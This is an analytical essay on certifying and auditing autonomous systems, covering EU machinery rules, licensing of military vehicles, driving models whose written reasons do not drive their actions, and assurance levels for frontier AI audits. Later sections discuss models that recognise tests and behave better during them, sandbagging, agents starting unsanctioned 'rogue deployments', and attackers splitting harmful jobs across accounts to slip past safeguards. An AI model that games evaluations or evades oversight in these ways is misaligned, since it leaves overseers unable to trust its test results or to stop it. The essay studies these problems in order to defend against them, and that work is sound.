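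The last row matters most, because developers normally freeze a safety-critical network before releasing it. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", but the ordinary meaning of the term suggests that it excludes frozen networks. Other parts of the regulation support this reading, such as the requirement that makers assess hazards from the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour after sale. The drafting history supports it too. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered AI systems that perform safety functions in general, and the final text narrowed this to systems with "self-evolving" behaviour. The AI Act, by contrast, defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which clearly includes systems that never adapt.

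The best argument for including frozen networks is the purpose of the rule. The regulation's introduction justifies outside assessment by citing traits such as opacity and dependence on data, which frozen networks still have. The narrow reading would also leave the two entries almost empty. They would cover networks that keep changing after the certifier has tested them, which are the hardest to certify, and omit frozen ones, which a certifier can test in the form that customers will use. Browning (2026), in *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety*, follows the broader reading, describing the coming rules as requiring independent assessment of machinery that uses machine learning for safety-critical functions. The wording supports the narrow reading better, but if a manufacturer relies on it, a national authority may disagree after the machines are on sale.

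A notified body may still have to assess a device that uses a frozen network. Devices that detect people are on a second list when makers sell them separately as safety components. Makers may assess these devices themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. There are few established standards for showing that a neural network reliably detects people, so many makers would have to use a notified body.

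Whether the software needs an outside assessment could also depend on the layout of the port's yard. Where there is a risk to people, an autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed, protected zone or carry devices that detect people and obstacles. The network performs a safety function if workers walk among the tractors, but the operator may not need it for safety if a fence and interlocked gates keep everyone out.

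The Machinery Regulation relies less on monitoring after sale than Regulation No. 185 does. Software-based safety systems of this kind must record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year so that a national authority can request it. The regulation does not require regular performance reports like those that makers of automated vehicles must send to their approval authority. Makers must tell the notified body about changes that might affect conformity, and any release of a retrained network could be such a change.

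### Four tractors and four kinds of approval

In December 2026, TÜV SÜD certified a terminal tractor that runs self-driving software from the Oxford company Oxa. Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026) identifies the tractor as the first model to use Oxa's NexSys platform. TÜV SÜD assessed its perception of its surroundings, collision avoidance and cybersecurity under the new Machinery Regulation, which was not yet compulsory. Browning reports that TÜV SÜD had not previously certified machinery in which AI performs safety functions.

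Three other self-driving tractors already had some form of TÜV SÜD approval, each covering something different. TÜV SÜD (2025) assessed the safety and cybersecurity concept of a tractor from Fernride, a Munich company, which it described as preparation for further steps towards the CE mark, which shows conformity with EU rules. The work included a full hazard analysis (Drastic News, *Safety and cybersecurity concept for autonomous terminal tractor tested*). Outrider, an American company, had its safety system certified against TÜV SÜD's own framework (Osborne, 2025). Embotech's tractor obtained a type-examination certificate for use in gated sites, according to EVMagz.

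| Tractor | What TÜV SÜD assessed | Against what |
|---|---|---|
| Fernride | Safety and cybersecurity concept | The old Machinery Directive |
| Outrider | Safety system | TÜV SÜD's own framework |
| Embotech | Functional and electrical safety, electromagnetic compatibility, cybersecurity | EU type examination for machinery |
| Oxa | Perception, collision avoidance, cybersecurity | The new Machinery Regulation |

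A port manager who read only "certified by TÜV SÜD" could easily think these approvals were equivalent. The numbers in the announcements don't help much either. Outrider's system has 14 mechanisms for more than 200,000 hazards, but the number of hazards depends on how finely its engineers divided them.

Oxa's certificate is the most relevant to learned software, because it covers the functions that have to detect a person and stop. However, the reported scope does not specify the rate of missed people, the range of weather or lighting, whether the network is frozen, or how TÜV SÜD will treat updates. EU law does not require a maker or a notified body to publish the test results. National authorities and the Commission can ask for them, but a buyer has to get them from the maker.

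The rate at which the system misses people could make a large difference. Suppose 20 tractors in a port each come close to a worker 50 times a day. If the system misses one person in 100,000, the port will have a miss about every 100 days, compared with about every 27 years if it misses one in ten million. Other safeguards would prevent some of these misses from causing injuries, but a buyer cannot tell from the certificate's reported scope which rate is closer to the system's actual one.

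The EU AI Act may later add requirements for such products. As adopted in 2024, it treats an AI safety component as high-risk if one of the product laws it lists already requires a third party to assess the product. The meaning of "self-evolving" therefore affects whether a tractor's network counts as high-risk. The Act leaves type-approved road vehicles largely to vehicle law, although the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. A tractor that goes on sale in 2027 will therefore need no assessment under the Act at that time, however "self-evolving" is interpreted.

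## Licensing an autonomous system task by task

A licence permits an autonomous system to do specified tasks in specified conditions, and the licensing authority widens that permission as evidence accumulates. Type approval and product certificates, by contrast, cover a finished design.

Aviation uses both certification and licensing. A regulator certifies a light aircraft's design once, for everyone who will fly it. A pilot who has qualified to fly that aircraft in clear weather needs a further rating to fly it through cloud. Drivers also need separate licences for motorcycles and buses, however well they drive a car. An autonomous vehicle does its own driving, so an authority could certify its brakes and sensors as a design and license its decision-making.

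### IDA's proposal for military systems

Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that does research for the US government, have proposed such licences for military systems in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016). They consider comprehensive testing impractical for machines that adapt or learn. They want developers to write an assurance case for each property that matters, such as safety, security or mission success. The evidence can include mathematical proofs about the software, test results, earlier certification of related claims and the system's record in similar conditions.

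Many of the tests would use a "normative oracle", which consists of a standard for good behaviour, a way to compare the system's behaviour with it, and a score. The oracle need not specify the best action in advance. For example, a tester can easily tell that a vehicle got stuck on rough ground, even if a good route was hard to choose beforehand.

A "controlling authority" would grant the licence. Tate and colleagues do not say which body this would be, but Tate's *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (2019) notes that the boards responsible for weapon, laser and software safety already work much like certifying bodies. For civilian cars, Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road* (2019) suggests a panel of outside experts, funded by licence fees.

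The licence would specify the permitted missions, the permitted environments and the concept of operations, which sets out how people and the machine work together. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) similarly treats permissions as pairs of a use and a context, and has regulators revise them repeatedly. These limits work only if someone can check them during a mission. For example, an operator can use a wind gauge to check a limit of 20 knots, but would have to guess whether the winds count as "light".

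In IDA's example, a reconnaissance drone first gets a licence for light winds over flat land. It then gets separate licences for stronger winds and for land with trees or buildings, but not for both together, and finally a general licence. If monitoring shows that the drone's decisions increasingly depart from the standard, the authority can recall it. If the drone learns or its software is updated, it needs a new licence, which may be wider or narrower than the old one.

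The proposal has no rule for how much evidence is enough. Tate and colleagues expect developers, testers and users to "know when they see it", which gives an authority little to enforce. They also concede that existing research offers few concrete methods for combining module licences into a licence for the whole system.

Machines that keep learning in service are the hardest to license, and a companion volume by Tate and colleagues calls for continuous certification of most of them. *Trustworthy Autonomy*, by another IDA team (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), advises the US defence department not to pursue such machines for now. It recommends instead recording new experiences in the field, retraining the software periodically and testing each new version before release. This is safer because the evidence for a licence comes from a particular version of the software and becomes less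 relevant with every change.

### Three licences for a supply vehicle

Suppose an army buys ten driverless vehicles to carry supplies at up to 15 kilometres an hour. An operator follows with a stop button until the fleet has made 3,000 clean trips in the same conditions, and then watches by video. A trip is clean if the vehicle endangers nobody and the operator never has to step in to prevent harm. All figures are invented.

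| | First licence | Second licence | Third licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | One road inside the base | The same road | Adds a track to an outpost |
| Conditions | Dry daylight | Adds night or rain, but not both | Adds rain at night |
| Operator | Follows | Watches by video in dry daylight, otherwise follows | Watches by video inside the base except in rain at night, otherwise follows |
| Evidence required | 300 clean trips on a test site | 3,000 clean trips under the first licence, plus 300 test trips at night and 300 in rain | 3,000 clean trips at night and 3,000 in rain under the second licence, plus 300 test trips on rough tracks and 300 in rain at night |

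A record of 300 trips without a failure supports an upper bound of one failure in 100 trips at 95% confidence, by the formula for a clean record. That bound is too weak for a vehicle operating on its own, but it may be acceptable with an operator close enough to stop the vehicle. After 3,000 clean trips, the bound falls to one in 1,000. Ten vehicles making ten trips a day each would complete 3,000 dry trips in 30 dry days. If it rains on one day in five, 3,000 wet trips would take five months.

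The second licence excludes rain at night because dry nights and wet days provide no direct evidence about headlights reflecting off a wet road.

Porter and colleagues suggest a way to gather evidence about a task before permitting it. They compare the machine to a junior doctor, who does low-risk work under supervision while senior doctors ask how the junior would handle harder cases. Under the second licence, for example, a supply vehicle has to stop and call its operator if something blocks the road. Its software could also record the detour it would have taken. If reviewers found no dangerous choice among 600 recorded detours, the bound on the rate of dangerous choices would be one in 200. But the vehicle never drove those detours, so the records are poor evidence of how it would have coped with soft ground further along.

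Suppose that, under the third licence, an update makes the vehicles swerve towards the verge to avoid puddles. Nobody is hurt, but the vehicles' score for road position falls below the standard. The authority could return them to the second licence while engineers retrain the software, or let them keep the third licence if the engineers restore the old version.

### Testing how the system decides

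A clean record is direct evidence only about situations the vehicles have encountered. IDA's researchers therefore want testers to assess the system's decision process as well as its results. Tate argues that if a system consistently acts for the right reasons, an authority can be confident that it will also behave well in untested situations.

Tate uses the example of a vehicle that hits a tree, which could happen for at least five reasons. Each would leave different traces in the vehicle's records:

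| What the records show | What went wrong | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The software detected nothing | It did not see the tree | Improve the sensors or training images |
| It detected a bush | It did not recognise a tree | Add examples of similar trees |
| It detected a tree but treated it as passable | It did not know that trees are solid | Correct the rule or retrain |
| It knew the tree was an obstacle but planned a path too close to it | It planned badly | Correct the planner |
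| It chose the tree over hitting a person | Perhaps nothing | Find out why it had no better option |

The crash is the same in every row, so a tester who saw only the crash could easily fix the wrong part. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues discuss an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian crossing a road at night in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018). Writing before the investigation had finished, they thought the software might have misclassified her as something harmless, misjudged her position, predicted that she would move out of the way or left the response to the safety driver. The NTSB later found the cause in the car's internal data. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept changing its classification of her and restarted its prediction of her path each time.

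Porter and colleagues say a system must at least record what its sensors received and what it did. To find which stage failed, testers also need records of the objects it detected, its internal model of its surroundings, the options it considered and the one it chose. They also need the time of each step, because a correct decision can come too late. The system has to make these records itself, because a person might write "fog" for two situations that look quite different to the software. The records also need protection. An enemy who could read them might work out how the system makes decisions, and one who could alter them might corrupt its later training.

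### When the stated reason is not the real one

Such records are most useful when the software has separate stages for detection, planning and choice. Porter and colleagues note that inside a single large neural network, it is unclear what to record between the input and the final output.

Even a clear label can mislead testers about what a network has learned to detect. Suppose everyone who steps in front of the supply vehicle during testing wears a high-visibility vest. A network that has learned to stop for vests will record "person" each time, just as a network that has learned to stop for people would. Testers can tell the two apart only by changing the input, for instance by having someone step out without a vest.

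Some newer driving models write out their reasons in ordinary language, but there is good evidence that these reasons often have little effect on the driving. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye*, trained driving models to write their reasoning before planning a path. Removing the reasoning barely changed the quality of the plans, while removing information about the car's own motion and route made them much worse. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave two models false reasons that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene. Each model planned nearly the same path whichever reason it received, as long as it had either camera images or the car's recent motion.

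*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, gives two explanations. Some models produce the text and the path from the same visual information, without making the path depend on the text. Others could use the text, but learn during training to go straight from the image to the path because that is easier.

An assessor who reads "slowing for a pedestrian" beside every safe stop may therefore have no more evidence than the stops themselves provide. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a better test, which changes the written reason, or removes from the image the object that the reason mentions, and measures whether the path changes. If testers erase the person from the images of 100 recorded stops for a person and the vehicle still stops in 40 of them, something else in those 40 scenes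 is enough to make it stop. This kind of test works on any network, but it can only detect influences that somebody thinks to remove.

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) proposes training models on examples that give the real reason for each path. A conventional, rule-based planner chooses the path, and software converts the planner's internal records into the written reason. However, the trained network is a different mechanism, and could still learn to choose the path and write the right reason separately. An authority would have to run the same tests on it before counting its reasons as evidence.

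### The defence department's 2025 guidebook

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) recommends task-based certification, which is close to IDA's licences. Testers divide a mission into smaller tasks, test the system on each one in realistic scenarios and measure accuracy, safety and time. The department can then certify the system only for the tasks it does well, much as people qualify step by step during training. Each programme chooses its own measures, and the guidebook warns that judging complex decisions can be subjective.

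To quantify risk, the guidebook suggests counting major and minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions, and plotting each over time so that testers can predict when the system will be good enough. It cautions that most of the models used for such curves do not account for changes in the environment, which is a serious limitation when each new licence changes the environment. Suppose the supply vehicle makes 40 incorrect decisions per 1,000 trips in its first month, 20 in the second and 10 in the third. If the trend continued, it would make five in the fourth. But if the vehicle starts driving to the outpost that month, the number could rise to 60 even though the software is no worse.

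The guidebook also recommends continuous testing, from early in development through the system's time in service. A single team would learn from each test before planning the next. This suits licences that are widened as experience accumulates, but the guidebook says that contracts may not provide for continuous testing and that current policy does not always support it.

The guidebook describes itself as "not a directive", and the binding requirements come from other documents. One instruction requires the department to test the systems it acquires. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. That directive does not explicitly apply to systems without weapons, so it would not cover an unarmed supply vehicle, although the guidebook recommends following the directive's principles for such systems.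 The army could therefore put the vehicle into service without certifying it task by task, as long as the vehicle met the general testing rules.

### Where the comparison with people fails

A human driving test is short. Suppose a candidate drives 15 kilometres without making a dangerous mistake. By the formula for a clean record, this supports only the claim that the candidate makes at most one dangerous mistake per 5 kilometres on average. Examiners can still grant a licence because they already know a lot about people. They assume that the candidate knows a child may follow a ball into the road, and that someone who can stop for a cyclist can also stop for a horse.

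A human licence tests some abilities and takes others for granted, and a machine may lack both kinds. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) therefore recommends listing both and testing the machine on them. For example, pilots have to know how to read notices about temporary hazards, so software that replaces a pilot would need tests in which it has to act on such notices. The list of assumed abilities will never be complete, because people rarely notice the common sense they rely on.

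*Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that familiar routines such as driving exams may build more trust than technical checklists. This is plausible but also dangerous, because the public may trust a machine that passes a familiar exam as much as it trusts a person who passes.

Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to have the same faults, which could affect a whole force at once. Suppose 20 supply vehicles set out and at least 15 have to arrive. If each has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that too few arrive is about one in 30 million. If they all fail in the same conditions, the chance is one in 100. Each vehicle is equally reliable in both cases, so a licence based only on the record of individual vehicles would not account for the difference.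 Human drivers also share weaknesses, such as tiredness at night, but they seldom all make the same mistake at the same moment.

Defenders of licensing can fairly reply that identical machines can share skills, evidence and corrections. Porter and colleagues point out that hospitals could quickly copy the skills of a proven robotic surgeon, whereas each human surgeon has to train and qualify separately. Ten supply vehicles with the same software can gather 3,000 trips' worth of evidence in a month, and engineers who fix a fault in one vehicle can fix it in all of them. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* cites American drug approval as proof that regulators can widen permissions step by step, but accepts that they could not use the same procedures for software.

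The reply is convincing for faults that appear in one vehicle first, but less convincing for a fault that stops the whole convoy on the same night. An authority could reduce that risk by limiting how many vehicles run new software, as well as where they may go. If half of the 20 vehicles kept the previous version, a fault introduced by the update would stop only the other ten, but a fault present in both versions could still stop them all.

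## Assurance levels for audits of general-purpose AI

A licence for a supply vehicle can list the permitted roads, weather conditions and top speed. Such a list is much harder to write for a general-purpose AI agent, a program built on a large language model that carries out tasks through other software, such as a web browser or an email account. One user might ask it to book a flight and the next to rewrite a payroll program. Its tools limit what it can do, but within those limits it has no fixed operational design domain, so an assessor cannot calculate what share of its operating conditions the tests have covered.

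There is also no agreed unit for an agent's failure rate. Cars have miles and aircraft have flying hours, but an assessor could count an agent's work in tasks, hours or single actions, such as running a command. Suppose two versions of a coding agent sometimes delete files they should have kept, with these invented results:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 100,000 | 100,000 |
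| Hours of work | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Actions taken | 1 million | 10 million |
| Wrongful deletions | 10 | 40 |
| Rate per task | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Rate per hour | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Rate per action | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 250,000 |

The new version takes on longer tasks. Its incident rate is four times higher per task and twice as high per hour, but 60% lower per action. A developer free to choose the unit would report the rate per action. None of the three rates accounts for severity, so deleting a draft counts the same as deleting a customer database.

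Some users also try to make the agent fail. A failure rate averaged over ordinary requests doesn't measure how often they will succeed, because they choose their requests to cause failures. If a safeguard against weapons advice fails for one wording in 100,000, an attacker who uses a script to try 300,000 wordings has a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that attackers have also split a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. No single request then looks like a failure.

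Agents change more often than vehicles. A developer can give an agent a new tool, loosen a filter or rewrite its standing instructions without retraining the model, and any of these can change its behaviour. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose grading how thoroughly an auditor has examined a developer. The lead author, Miles Brundage, once headed policy research at OpenAI and founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits. The proposal covers "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would use non-public information to check a company's claims about four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Each audit would have an AI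 Assurance Level (AAL):

| Level | Duration | Access | Scope | Conclusion an auditor might draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal documents | One system | In three weeks of tests, we found no evidence that it can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs and training data; interviews across the company | One or more systems, and company practices | We reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule |
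| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; any process, decision or relevant employee | The whole company | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | The whole company, including attempts to deceive | The company kept to the agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion |

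The levels differ most in what the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements. They would notice a model that writes working attack code in standard tests, but could miss an ability that takes unusual skill to elicit, or a second model that the company did not mention. AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They can catch a company that reports only its favourable test results, and they check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

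An AAL-3 auditor can look for hidden work by accounting for the company's computing power. If its chips could have done 100 units of work in a month, and declared training and services used 97, an undeclared training run that month can have used at most three. The remaining risk is a very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system. AAL-4 is meant to detect even that, using several independent teams, physical tests of chips and rewards for whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea from arms control, and suggest it could one day be used to verify an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

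Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

The extra scope at higher levels matters because a finding about one system may not apply to the rest of the company. An auditor might confirm that a public chatbot has good filters while engineers at the company use an unfiltered model with access to the company's servers. Thieves who copied the chatbot's weights could also run the model without the filters.

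### A dangerous system with a high grade

Like the Common Criteria's levels for security products, an AAL describes the depth of the examination. Suppose one company's agent can move money and administer servers. Auditors spend two years on an AAL-3 audit and conclude that staff routinely switch off the agent's safeguards. Another company's model only summarises documents and has no access to tools. Auditors find nothing dangerous in a three-week AAL-1 audit. The first company's system is much more dangerous, but its audit has the higher grade, which means readers can rely on the finding that staff switch off the safeguards.

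Brundage and colleagues accept that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that safeguards are very poor. Their examples are mostly favourable because they expect companies to fix problems before the results are published. That is good for safety, but a reader of the final report may not learn how poor the safeguards were when the audit began. This omission matters because a company that repairs a serious fault only after an auditor finds it probably has others.

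### Practice in 2026

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing work at AAL-1. Their example was a review by the non-profit AI evaluator METR of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models.

They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, perhaps defined as companies that, in the past year, had produced a system within three months of the best. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect trade secrets. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, but with heavy investment they might be possible in early and late 2027 respectively. Much of the difficulty is in knowing that the evidence leaves out nothing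 important, such as an employee carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

No audit published since then appears to state an AAL. The closest is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning they write out before acting, and to private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust against efforts to stop them. The attention to company practices resembles AAL-2, while the one-month assessment window is closer to AAL-1. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. AVERI also plans pilot audits, although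 Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes its role as getting auditing started rather than becoming the auditor.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

An auditor whose client chooses and pays it has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues agree, citing the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard. They want a ban on fees that depend on the result, public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit, which could be insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry. They do not recommend a specific option because there is little evidence on how well these work, but they want progress towards an alternative to client payment by the end of 2026.

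The usual limit on how much of an auditor's fees can come from one client fits the frontier AI industry badly. Auditing rules elsewhere often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. If a firm audited only six frontier developers, at least one would provide about 17% or more. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may need to be higher, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client.

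Even if someone else paid, the auditor would still depend on the company for access. METR's pilot let any company withdraw silently before approving the release of its private information, and METR objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR acknowledges that it made such choices partly because it needed good working relationships with the companies. It stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to veto the report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. But if ten companies began such a process and the three with the worst results withdrew, the public would see only seven reassuring reports. A legal duty to complete and publish the audit would address this better than changing who pays.

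### A few hundred specialists

Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of frontier AI employ only a few hundred people. METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff, and the British government's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. If an AAL-2 audit took 15 people six months, auditing ten developers a year would require the equivalent of 75 full-time staff, which the field could just about supply. If an AAL-3 audit took 40 people a full year, auditing the same ten developers would require 400.

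The proposed solution is to combine firms under a lead auditor, who would take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists in, say, biological weapons or computer security. Academics could train as part-time auditors, and a new accreditation programme would certify people at several levels of skill. Brundage and colleagues think this could provide broad coverage at the lower assurance levels but concede that the field could not immediately meet demand for the highest ones.

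Combining firms may be difficult. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that large accounting firms know how to check an organisation against written rules but have not yet built expertise in frontier models into their methods, while evaluation laboratories know the models but do not usually certify compliance. Both writers co-founded an AI assurance company and so have an interest in the demand for auditors, but their description of the gap is fair. A law that required many audits before enough people could do them would encourage quick, shallow ones. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge this risk, and therefore want regular public estimates of how many audits the field can carry out at a given quality.

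### A grade that looks like a score

An AAL describes the evidence for a judgement about a company without giving the judgement, so a company at AAL-3 is not necessarily safer than one at AAL-1. Many readers will assume that it is, and existing letter grades for AI companies add to the risk of confusion because they do rate safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, had given Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, these grades average the opinions of seven experts who read public documents and companies' survey answers, which is fairly thin evidence.

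Brundage and colleagues would require each audit report to give its scope, level, conclusions, reasoning and any reservations. The public would get a standard summary, and the level would lapse when the system changed materially. They know from financial auditing that these measures may not be enough, because investors still tend to believe that an audit rules out fraud. Their proposal may even encourage the confusion, since they expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that use audited models, when insurers should care about what the auditor found. A simple precaution would be to always print the finding with the level, as in "AAL-3: safeguards inadequate".

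### When a model recognises a test

Any audit that relies on testing assumes that the system behaves in tests as it does in use. Volkswagen broke this assumption with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. On the road, some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model could learn to do something similar in training without anyone intending it, because tests often differ from real work in ways it can detect, such as invented company names or an unrealistically easy chance to misbehave.

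If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its tested behaviour is no longer a sample of its deployed behaviour. Suppose an agent completes 30,000 test tasks without a harmful action. The formula for a clean record gives an upper bound of one harmful action in 10,000 tasks at 95% confidence. But if the agent recognised 90% of the tests, only the other 3,000 are evidence about real use, and the bound weakens to one in 1,000. If it recognised all of them, the record supports no bound.

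| Share of tests recognised | Tests that are evidence about real use | Bound on harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 tasks |
| 90% | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 tasks |
| 99% | 300 | 1 in 100 tasks |
| All | 0 | None |

Assessors seldom know which row of the table applies to the agent they are testing. An agent that recognised 99% of the tests and did harm in one real task in 500 would still have a 55% chance of completing every test without doing harm. Running more tests of the same kind helps only if the agent fails to recognise some of them.

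Brundage and colleagues treat this as part of a wider problem of models and companies gaming tests. They want auditors to make tests resemble real use and keep them secret from the developer. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors would also examine a model's internals for signs of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Secrecy stops a developer from training the model on the answers, but the model may still recognise an unfamiliar test as a test. Monitoring real use avoids the problem if the model behaves the same when monitored. But it produces evidence only after people start using the system, which is too late for a failure that must never happen.

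### The Illinois audit law

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect in January 2027, and the annual audits begin in 2028. They apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model.

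The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts on the safety of such models. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may choose and pay the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the findings. The ban covers only financial interests, so research ties would not disqualify an evaluation laboratory, although Malackowski and Malackowski suggest that they would disqualify many. An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill for access, as METR does, could also qualify.

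The Illinois General Assembly did not require auditors to have accreditation, a licence or a place on a register, so a developer could hire a firm that no outside body had assessed. Other states are starting with the auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an advocacy group's account from October 2026, reports that California will set up a register and bar unregistered people from offering AI audits, while Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose an oversight body, like the one for auditors of American public companies, that could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's credentials. They want several governments to endorse its standards, and suggest that several could appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government controls it.

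Illinois auditors will check compliance with one section of the Act, which requires each developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. One such risk is that a model helps to build a weapon and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. The framework must describe how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, but the developer sets the threshold. If one developer promised extra safeguards once a model helped 10% of novices to complete a dangerous laboratory task, and another set the figure at 50%, both could pass by keeping their promises. An agent that often deleted customers' files would usually fall outside the audit because the harm is too small.

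Auditors are entitled to all "materials reasonably necessary" for this work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The section does not explicitly require them to test a model, and it sets no assurance level. One auditor might read documents for three weeks and another might spend six months repeating the company's tests, and both could report that the developer had "substantially complied". Readers could tell these audits apart only from the description of methods that each report must include. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

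A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The maximum first penalty is about what Brundage and colleagues expect a single AAL-2 audit to cost.
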